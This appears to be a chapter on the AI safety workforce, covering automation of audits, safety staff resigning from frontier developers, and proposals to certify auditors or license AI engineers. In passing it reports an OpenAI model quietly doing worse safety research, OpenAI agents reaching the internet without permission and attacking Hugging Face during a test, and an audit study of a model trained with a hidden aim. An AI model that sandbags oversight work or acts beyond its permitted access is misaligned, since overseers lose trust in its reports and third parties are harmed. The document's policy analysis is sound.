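Epoch AI tested models on work closer to an auditor's job. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as planning a research project, and judged the results as they would a colleague's. The two best models averaged 65% in October. Three weeks later, in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points more than GPT-6.2 Astra, which averaged 65%. But none of the six models in that round met Epoch's standard for an employee on any task.

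The models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. An auditor that did the same could run every test correctly and still overlook the result that mattered. However, Epoch's tasks are not safety audits, and these weaknesses may not last, since the best score rose from 65% to 82% in three weeks.

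Developers also have to consider whether a model is making an honest effort. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without saying so.

AI could reduce the number of people working on safety or let the same people do more. If it did half the work in the staffing example, 28 people could do the same evaluations and audits, or 56 could do twice as many. The demand for checking may also grow, because a model that designs good experiments can speed up the development of more capable models as well as safety research.

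The safety jobs that could employ the most people are probably also the most exposed to automation. Reading alerts and running routine checks in a bank, for example, are easier to automate than investigating a new kind of accident. Wilensky argued that an occupation is weak if its knowledge is easily programmed, and much of the work that could employ millions may rely on such knowledge. McGregor's forecast for 2040 therefore depends on AI spreading through the economy faster than the work of supervising it is automated.

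### Which tasks need an accountable person?

Some decisions should stay with people even if AI becomes better at the analysis behind them. A person should decide:

- how much risk the public has to accept
- whether to start, stop or restart a dangerous test
- whether an audit supports the company's claims
- whether to penalise a company or withdraw its certificate

One reason to have a person sign an audit report is that penalties deter only people who have something to lose. An auditor who signs a false report can lose a licence, a job or a lawsuit. An AI system has no career or savings, so the penalties have to fall on the people who chose to rely on it. If no person signs, the company and the supplier of the auditing software can each blame the other.

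Another reason is that an AI auditor may have the same faults as the model it examines, particularly if one company trained both. A human can miss things too, but is less likely to miss the same things. When officials decide how much risk is acceptable, the people who bear that risk can question them or vote out the government, but they have no similar power over a model.

The accountable person does not have to do all the work. A senior accountant signs accounts that juniors have checked, and an AI safety auditor could sign a report based on tests that AI agents ran. But the signature means little if the person cannot check the evidence. Someone approving 500 AI findings in an eight-hour day has less than a minute for each, and will soon approve them without reading them. A regulator could limit each auditor to fewer findings a day, or require the auditor to repeat a random sample of the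 tests, as the engineers in Gujarat did.

### Should safety staff work for frontier developers?

Safety staff also have to decide whom to work for, and in the autumn of 2026 several employees publicly left frontier developers. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprints his statement, in which he accused Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives". Coxon had worked on pretraining at both companies, so he had helped build the models he was warning about, but he was not a safety researcher. According to *Good people refuse to do bad things* (Antonin, 2026), he left two months before he would have received his shares.

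David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, quit in October. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026), he wrote in The Atlantic that the company "has thrived by trial and error" and that the stakes of its failures are growing. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he had written the safety reports for 12 launches and that he blamed the company's culture rather than a missing rule. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety and security practices. If Robinson is right, hiring more people to write safety reports would change little.

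Days later, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist whose research helped create modern AI, published a letter titled *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026). He grants that safety-minded staff have real reasons to stay, chiefly access to information and resources that the public lacks. But he argues that safety work inside the companies is not slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with the companies' main goal of making the next model easier to ship. The letter invites readers to join people like him, and Bengio needs staff himself for LawZero, a non-profit he founded that is trying to build AI that is safe by design. The governments of Canada and Germany have promised more than $200 million for that work.

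#### Does safety work speed up the race?

Critics charge that safety staff can increase the danger in two ways. One is through their technical work, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of whom cared mainly about safety, showed how to train AI on human judgements of its behaviour. OpenAI later used the approach to build ChatGPT from a model that only continued text, and ChatGPT set off much of today's competition.

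Suppose each new model has a 2% chance of causing a disaster, and a safety team cuts that to 1%. If the company releases the same number of models, the team has halved the risk. But if the team's work lets the company release three models instead of one, the total risk rises from 2% to about 3%. The team reduces the total risk only if the company releases fewer than twice as many models as it would have otherwise. Nobody knows the real figures, and the team's effect on risk looks better if rivals would have released similar models anyway.

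The other criticism is that safety staff make a company look more trustworthy than it is. Their names and reports may reassure customers, politicians and new recruits even if managers ignore them. The record is mixed. OpenAI's executives dismissed the security warnings they received before the July break-in. But Anthropic could not have moved so many employees to alignment so quickly in November without people who knew the subject.

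#### The case for staying

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher, left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic to help write the description of how its model Claude should behave. He defends the decision in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025), though he puts the chance that advanced AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more and thinks a wiser world would not yet allow any company, including Anthropic, to build superintelligence. In his view, only the likelihood that someone else will build it anyway could justify trying.

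Carlsmith thinks Anthropic probably does more good than harm, but his case does not depend on that, because one person's work can be useful inside a harmful organisation. He agrees that the world needs ways to restrain AI development. But a pause mainly gives people time to learn how to make AI safe, and someone has to do that research. A company can also promote restraint by sharing evidence of danger or supporting regulation.

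Carlsmith has weaker answers to some other objections. He accepts that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent and that he is adding to the problem. He negotiated the right to publish freely on everything except his work for the company, a right that a junior employee might not get, and he admits that colleagues and salary could still change his views. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of his essay asked why he was comfortable taking shares, arguing that people who judge whether a model is safe should not stand to lose huge sums if they decide it isn't. Carlsmith had promised to live so that he could afford to lose the money, but it would be simpler for companies to pay such staff without shares. Anthropic already bars its outside evaluators from owning any.

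Leaving also has drawbacks. If the most cautious people leave, less cautious people will make the decisions, and fewer employees will be able to recognise or report a danger. Those who stay can also speak publicly. In *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, Nolan (2026) notes that Coxon's departure differed from earlier ones in that important staff still at Anthropic endorsed his warning. One of them, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research there, wrote that the company was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence. He and Coxon seem to agree about the danger but disagree about where they can do the most to reduce it.

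#### Working outside the developers

Joe Benton, one of the researchers behind TASTE, left Anthropic's safety team in late August to join METR and check AI companies from outside. *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026) argues that governments will not be willing to slow development while only insiders can see how fast it is going. He wants to show that independent checks are possible, so that the public can demand them.

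METR is small, so one experienced researcher adds proportionally more there than at a developer with hundreds of safety staff. But METR reviews Anthropic, and Gyges already complains that the two are too close. American accounting rules partly address this problem by barring anyone who moves from a company to its audit firm from taking part in audits of any period when they worked for the company. AI evaluators could adopt the same rule, though in such a small field it would sometimes exclude the most knowledgeable person.

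Some security specialists would steer most newcomers away from both groups. They argue that safety depends on how an organisation uses a model, that most of the unfilled work is in ordinary companies, and that a newcomer can start there without waiting for one of a few hundred sought-after jobs. Their argument is convincing for people whose skills are in medicine, banking or computer security, and for anyone mainly concerned about harm that is already happening.

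The case for working outside the leading developers is less convincing for someone who can study the inner workings of models. That work requires the models and a lot of computing power, and the leading developers have most of both. Outside evaluators can do some of it if developers give them access, so every agreement to give outsiders access also weakens the best reason for safety researchers to work at these companies.

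## What would an AI safety profession need, and should AI developers be licensed?

Doctors who resign from a hospital on principle keep their medical licence and will work to the same standards at the next one, but safety researchers who resign from a frontier developer have no licence and may find quite different standards at their next employer. Some lawyers, computing societies and officials want to change this by turning work on AI into a profession.

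One proposal is to license the people who build AI, which would require a law and cover most of the engineers at every AI company. Another is to certify the people who audit it, so that customers and regulators can tell which auditors are competent. Certification can start voluntarily with a few hundred people, and Britain is trying this.

### The requirements

A profession needs a body of knowledge that its members can teach, examine and use to tell good work from bad. AI safety has part of one. Competent testers know, for example, that a few hundred clean runs prove little about rare failures. But they have no agreed way to estimate the chance of a catastrophe from such results, so two competent testers can reach different conclusions from the same evidence. They also use terms differently. *Going pro?* (2025), by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, studied how AI assurance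 could become a profession. According to Computer Weekly, it found that relying on market incentives instead of regulation would require organisations to create shared definitions and practices.

Training has to combine this knowledge with supervised practice. British trainee accountants usually work under supervision for about three years while they take their exams. Most AI safety fellowships last a few months, no outside body accredits them, and there are too few senior people to supervise their graduates.

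Controlled entry keeps out people who have not learned the work. A country can restrict who uses a title or who performs a task. In Britain anyone may call themselves an accountant, but only members of certain bodies may use the title "chartered accountant". Only a registered auditor may sign the audit that the law requires of larger companies. AI safety has no protected title. More than 50 people from the field met at a workshop in September 2025 and discussed the basic question of what it means to be a responsible AI practitioner, according to techUK (2025), a trade association.

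A duty to the public settles what members of a profession should do when a client's wishes conflict with the public interest. American auditors have a precise duty of this kind. If they find a serious illegal act and the company's managers do not deal with it, they must tell the board, and the Securities and Exchange Commission must be notified within days. An AI evaluator who finds something alarming usually has only a contract for guidance. The computing societies' codes mention the public interest but give little guidance on what an evaluator should do in that situation.

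Members also need protection when they report a danger or refuse to contribute to one. California's SB 53 and European law protect some people who report dangers, but hardly anything protects an engineer who refuses to contribute.

Disciplinary powers help enforce a profession's other rules. An evaluator who does careless work on a frontier model may lose the respect of colleagues, but no tribunal can stop them from doing the next evaluation. If developers prefer lenient evaluators, the careless one may even get more work.

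A profession needs a body to write its code of conduct, keep its register and hear complaints, and that body is usually an association. AI already has several, including the AI Evaluator Forum for testing organisations and the International Association of Algorithmic Auditors. None of them represents the whole field or can expel anyone from it.

The last requirement is a task that the law reserves for members of the profession. Illinois has created a suitable task by requiring audits of AI developers, but there is no recognised group of qualified people to reserve it for. Reserving a task matters because it gives people a reason to qualify. Hardly anyone took the American licensing exam for software engineers, because most of them could work without a licence.

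### What do today's certificates test?

Several associations already sell qualifications in checking AI. The table shows three of the better known.

| Certificate | Issued by | What the holder has done |
|---|---|---|
| CertifAIEd, for individuals | IEEE, an engineering society | Passed an exam on assessing AI for transparency, accountability, bias and privacy |
| AI Governance Professional | IAPP, the privacy association | Passed a multiple-choice exam on AI law, risk and governance |
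| Advanced in AI Audit | ISACA, an association of IT auditors | Passed a multiple-choice exam on auditing AI, after qualifying as an auditor |

IEEE also uses the CertifAIEd name for product certification. An authorised assessor compares a system, such as a bank's lending software, with criteria in the same four areas. The assessment could reveal that the bank cannot explain why it refused someone a loan, or that nobody is responsible for correcting mistaken refusals.

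These certificates are useful to employers who buy ordinary AI systems. They are poor evidence that someone could audit a frontier developer, because none requires the candidate to find a dangerous capability or a hidden behavior in a working model.

A safety profession could set a practical exam. For *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to pursue a secret aim, then asked four teams to investigate it without telling them what was wrong. Three teams found the aim. The fourth team, which did not, could use the model only as a customer would, without access to its internal workings or training data. An examining body could give candidates a similar model and see who finds the fault. It would need a new model for each sitting, since the answer would soon leak, and would have to give every candidate the same access.

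### Britain's plan

Britain has the most developed official plan for a profession of AI checkers. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, valued the country's AI assurance market at £1.01 billion in 2024 and said it could pass £18.8 billion by 2035 if Britain removed the barriers to using AI. The plan was therefore about economic growth as well as safety.

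According to techUK's summary, it set out to help buyers who could not tell how good an assurance company's services were. One remedy was to accredit the companies, but accreditation has to rest on technical standards, and ICAEW, an institute of chartered accountants, notes that these are still limited in number and scope. The government chose to start by certifying individuals instead, and AI auditors will probably be the first to get a professional certificate.

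In June 2026 it launched an AI Assurance Stakeholder Consortium to do the preparatory work, led by BCS, the British Computer Society. BCS lists what the consortium should produce in its first year:

1. A framework of the skills that people in AI assurance need.
2. A voluntary code of ethics and a process for registration.
3. A statement of what information assurance providers need from the companies they examine.
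4. Recommendations on data standards, and on fitting British qualifications to foreign ones.
5. Recommendations on how the occupation could become a formally recognised profession.

Andy Burnham became prime minister in July and abolished the department behind the plan within six weeks of the launch. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* that most of the department's work went to a new business department, while online safety and digital duties went elsewhere. Ball (2026) writes in *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* that experts were divided over the changes. The government's website now marks the roadmap as a document of the previous government.

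The consortium survived, and Kanishka Narayan, who had announced it as a junior minister, was promoted and now attends cabinet as minister for AI. By September, techUK's *One year on* (2026) had reported work on the code, the skills framework and the information requirements. But the sector still had no agreed skills framework and no professional body.

The new government appears to be putting expertise inside the state first. Narayan's statement to Parliament on 12 October, *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), covered testing by the AI Security Institute, responses to incidents, computer security and ways to verify developers' claims, but did not mention an assurance profession or licences. In a speech the same day, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI* (Narayan, 2026), he recalled that Britain's early factory laws achieved little until 1833, when the state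 appointed four inspectors for thousands of mills. The government has not ruled out licensing, however. In September, Narayan told a parliamentary committee that he was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration" (Narayan, 2026).

A voluntary register is also limited because someone struck off it can go on working. It will matter only if customers insist on registered people. techUK says that investors, insurers and purchasing departments increasingly ask for evidence of assurance, so some might insist on registration. The government could help by hiring only registered auditors.

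The eight founding members of the consortium designing the profession include national bodies for standards, accreditation and measurement, and the Ada Lovelace Institute, but no organisation that mainly tests frontier models. Their first code will therefore probably suit someone checking a hospital's software better than someone checking whether a model could help make a weapon.

### The British Computer Society's position

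BCS would go further than the consortium and cover the people who build AI systems as well as those who check them. Its 2024 report *Living with AI and Emerging Technologies* recommended that every technologist in a high-stakes role, particularly in AI, should be a registered professional who meets independent standards of competence and ethics. It also recommended good ways to report unethical instructions from an employer.

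Its deputy president, Emma Logan, repeated the argument after the attack on Hugging Face. O'Sullivan (2026), in *AI industry needs to 'professionalise'*, reports that she compared AI with medicine, law and engineering, which introduced qualifications and oversight after society had learned, sometimes painfully, what happens without them. She added that professionals must sometimes challenge a decision even when it is awkward to do so.

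Logan also said that four out of five BCS members wanted recognised ethical training or certification. People who have joined a professional body are more likely to approve of professional bodies, so the figure shows little about AI engineers in general. BCS would also gain members and influence if registration became normal. Both facts are reasons to let someone other than BCS decide whether registration should be compulsory, though neither makes BCS's argument wrong.

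### Sharma's case for a builder's licence

During the Covid-19 pandemic, developers produced hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients or predict how ill they would become. A review of 62 of them found none fit for clinical use. Chinmayi Sharma, a law professor at Fordham University, blames engineers for making basic mistakes with data and methods and then letting hospitals have the tools. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath* (2025), she argues that engineers who risked losing a licence would have hesitated to do so.

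Sharma thinks governments know too little to regulate the details of AI engineering and that courts rarely give victims a remedy. Her scheme would therefore make the engineers regulate one another, with legal force behind them:

1. Congress would create a federal licensing board. It would include members of the public, and no more than half of it would be practising AI engineers.
2. Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. Academic research and open-source work would not require one. Training a model would count as AI engineering, and the board would decide whether preparing data or testing models did too.
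3. The board and professional associations would write detailed technical and ethical standards, and revise them as the science changed.
4. Colleagues or members of the public could report an engineer. The board would investigate, hold a hearing in serious cases, and could impose a fine, retraining, suspension or loss of the licence.
5. Injured people could sue an engineer for malpractice, as patients sue doctors.

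The malpractice rule would also protect careful engineers. A jury would have to judge them by their profession's accepted practice, with help from expert witnesses, and could not assume negligence just because something went wrong. The rule would protect engineers who followed a respected minority view too.

On large teams, everyone can claim that the mistake was in someone else's part. Sharma would make the person who approves an AI product responsible for everything from the training data to the last test. The idea comes from structural engineering. After walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City in 1981, killing 114 people, one engineer argued that each engineer was responsible only for his own part of the design. The American Society of Civil Engineers rejected this and held that whoever puts a seal on the final design is responsible for all of it.

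A rule that one engineer must sign off on a frontier model would make it clear whom to blame, but one person may be unable to do what it requires. A structural engineer can calculate the load on a walkway from the drawings, but nobody can predict a frontier model's behavior from its design, so an honest engineer might have to refuse to sign.

The exemption for research is a more serious gap. Sharma compares it with medicine, where a scientist studying a new treatment in a laboratory does not need a doctor's licence. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test. If "research" covers tests like this, the scheme would exempt some of the most dangerous work.

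Her example of a good standard, American psychiatrists' manual of mental disorders, took thousands of experts six years to write. Six years ago the leading language model was GPT-3, which could not do most of the things that worry people about today's models. An AI board would have to work faster, issuing short, provisional rules and replacing them often.

### Does a licence protect someone who refuses?

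Sharma's most attractive claim is that a licence would protect engineers from their employers. A hospital cannot order a doctor to see twice as many patients if that would mean treating them negligently. Similarly, if the profession banned the open release of very capable models, Meta could not make its engineers release one. In *Setting a Higher Bar* (2023), Sharma adds that the employer would probably pay for malpractice insurance and could be liable itself, so it would have its own reasons not to give such orders. The licence would also make it easier for engineers who quit to find another job or start a company.

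American courts have given mixed answers on whether a professional code protects an employee. Grace Pierce, a doctor at the drug company Ortho, opposed further work on a medicine for infants and other patients because it contained a lot of saccharin, which she thought might be harmful. The company took her off the project, and she resigned and sued. In 1980 New Jersey's highest court agreed that an employer may not dismiss someone for refusing to violate a clear public policy, and that a professional code can sometimes express one. She still lost, because the general duty in the Hippocratic oath did not clearly forbid the research.

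Diana Mariani, a Colorado accountant, had a stronger position. She said her employer fired her for refusing to produce misleading financial figures. In 1996 the Colorado Supreme Court allowed her to sue, because the state board's rules for licensed accountants prohibited such figures. The two cases suggest that a vow to "do no harm" would give AI engineers little protection, while a specific rule might give them a good deal. One such rule could require engineers to stop any test in which an agent reaches the internet without permission. OpenAI's staff could have cited it when they saw agents do this, weeks before the attack on Hugging Face.

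A right to sue does not stop the employer from finding someone more willing to do the work. The protection works well only if the replacement has to obey the same rule and expects the same penalty for breaking it. Even then, managers control pay, promotion and the choice of projects. Many of the Boeing employees who approved designs for the Federal Aviation Administration felt undue pressure despite their legal authority.

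### Regulating the function

Any general licence for "AI engineers" would require a definition of who counts as one. A frontier model depends on people who collect data, write training software, manage computers and design tests, and AI now does some of this work. Companies could avoid a narrow definition by renaming jobs, while a broad one might require a student to get permission to adjust a small model for a local shop.

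A government could avoid much of this by regulating a function, whatever the job title of the person who performs it. Britain did this in banking after the financial crisis. From 2016, a bank had to get regulators' approval for the people who performed certain senior functions, such as managing risk, and write down what each was responsible for. Regulators could then act against the person as well as the bank. In 2018 they fined Jes Staley, the chief executive of Barclays, about £642,000 for trying to identify a whistleblower, though he kept his job.

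AI assurance has nothing comparable. As BCS points out, no single regulatory requirement determines who in a British organisation is responsible for it. A law for frontier developers could name four functions:

- approving a dangerous test
- restarting a test after an alarm
- signing the safety case for a new model
- signing an outside audit

If six developers each needed one person and a deputy for every function, the regulator would have to approve 48 people, compared with thousands of engineers under a general licence. The functions would cover internal research as well as products, whether a person or an AI agent wrote the code.

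This scheme would do less than Sharma's to change how ordinary engineers behave. A company might also give the responsibility to someone too junior to refuse or too busy to understand the evidence, so the regulator would have to check that each responsible person had the authority, time and information to say no.

### What does licensing do to quality and prices?

Economists' studies of many occupations give reason to be wary of licensing too widely. A 2015 report from the Obama administration, *Occupational Licensing: A Framework for Policymakers*, reviewed the research and found that stricter licensing was associated with higher prices in 9 of 11 studies, but with better quality in only 2 of 12. The estimated price increases ranged from 3% to 16%.

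Some studies tested whether stricter licensing improves quality. *Does Regulation Affect Economic Outcomes?* (Kleiner and Kudrle, 2000) examined the teeth of new US Air Force recruits. Recruits from states with strict rules for dentists had no healthier teeth than the others, although dentists in those states charged more. *Consumer Protection in an Online World*, by Farronato and colleagues, used data from a website where people hire tradespeople to work on their homes. Stricter licensing meant less competition and higher prices, but customers were no more satisfied.

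Licensing also reduces the number of people who do the work. *How Much of Barrier to Entry is Occupational Licensing?* (Blair and Chung, 2019) compared neighbouring areas on either side of state borders and estimated the reduction at 17% to 27%.

But licences have sometimes saved lives. *Occupational Licensing and Maternal Health* (Anderson and colleagues, 2020) studied American midwives between 1900 and 1940, when states and cities began to license them at different times. Requiring a licence reduced mothers' deaths by roughly 6% to 7%. Many midwives then had little or no formal training, so even a basic requirement could help.

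Sharma accepts that some licences are absurd. She notes that American states, on average, require ten times as many days of training for cosmetologists as for emergency medical technicians. But she argues that even strong critics of licensing accept it where customers cannot judge the quality of a service themselves, and that AI is an extreme case of this.

Her reply is reasonable. Most of the research concerns work that mainly affects the customer, whereas an AI failure could harm people who never used the product, so customer satisfaction would not prove that a system is safe. But this doesn't show that a licensing exam would identify the engineers who build safer systems. The midwives' examiners knew that clean hands prevented infection, but an AI board would know much less about which habits prevent accidents.

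Licensing frontier auditors would do more harm by reducing their number than by raising prices. If an audit cost $2 million, a 16% increase would add $320,000, which a leading developer could easily afford. But if the country needed 56 full-time auditors and evaluators and licensing reduced their number by 17% to 27%, it would be short of about 10 to 15 people in a field that already has too few. Regulators could limit the loss by accepting practical experience in place of a degree, paying for the exam and letting newcomers work under supervision.

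#### Would licences protect the largest companies?

Sharma would rather license engineers than companies because engineers keep their licences when they change jobs. A group that leaves Google could use its licences to show investors that it is qualified. But Google can pay for courses and insurance for thousands of employees, while a five-person start-up might struggle to cover even one.

Practitioners may also use a licensing board to keep out competitors. In North Carolina, a board made up mostly of dentists ordered non-dentists to stop whitening teeth. In 2015 the Supreme Court ruled that such a board can be liable under competition law unless the state actively supervises it. Sharma relies partly on this ruling to prevent an AI board from shutting out competitors. But the ruling concerns state boards, and competition law generally does not apply to federal agencies, so the federal board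 she proposes might be exempt. Her proposal would then depend mainly on its other safeguards, such as members from outside the industry.

### Is there enough knowledge to examine?

The ACM opposed licensing software engineers in 1999 partly because experts did not agree on which methods produced safe software. Critics of licensing can say the same about AI today. Sharma answers that no profession has complete knowledge, and that doctors prescribe some drugs without knowing exactly why they work. She argues that a standard can still forbid the worst practices, and points out that some people build models without understanding the basic statistics they need.

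Her answer works better for ordinary products than for frontier AI systems. Doctors can test a drug on thousands of patients and see how many recover, even if they do not understand why. Nobody can repeat the release of a superintelligent system thousands of times. An examiner can check whether a candidate knows the common mistakes in testing a model, but cannot yet certify that the candidate knows how to make the most capable systems safe.

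The problem is smaller for auditors, who can be competent without being able to guarantee safety, as long as they can recognise weak evidence and report what remains unknown. A certificate could list the skills it covers and expire after a year or two, so that holders have to keep up with the field.

### Could developers move abroad?

A developer that dislikes a country's licence could train its models elsewhere. In other industries, countries address this by making compliance a condition of access to their markets. A foreign drug factory that supplies American patients must meet American standards, and foreign firms that audit companies listed in the United States must register with the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. An AI law could require an approved person to sign the safety case for any model sold in the country, wherever the developer trained it.

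That would protect customers from a poorly tested product but do little about dangerous research abroad. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were not for sale, and similar agents could have attacked from any country with an internet connection. Governments would have to recognise one another's approvals and agree on rules for internal tests. Moving abroad would also be hard for a developer, which needs large data centres, scarce chips and staff who may not want to leave. A modest requirement would probably drive few companies away, while an expensive licence for every engineer might persuade some to hire elsewhere.

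### Where is AI safety on Wilensky's sequence?

AI safety has completed the first of Harold Wilensky's five stages in becoming a profession, since more than a thousand people do the work full time. It is partway through the second, which is establishing training schools. Fellowships and courses train thousands of people, but no accredited school offers a standard qualification. The third stage is forming a professional association. The field has several small or specialised ones, and older bodies such as BCS and IAPP are competing to serve it.

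No country yet licenses people to do AI safety work, which is the fourth stage, but Britain has started writing a code of ethics, which is the fifth. The code may therefore exist before any law gives someone the power to enforce it, and before the people it covers have their own association.

Wilensky attributed such departures from the usual order to struggles for power and status. In Britain, the more likely reason is that the government wanted a profession before its members had organised one. AI auditors have the best prospect of reaching the fourth stage, because laws like the one in Illinois already require the work they do. No comparable law has made a licence necessary for the engineers who build the models, and most of them can expect to keep working without one.
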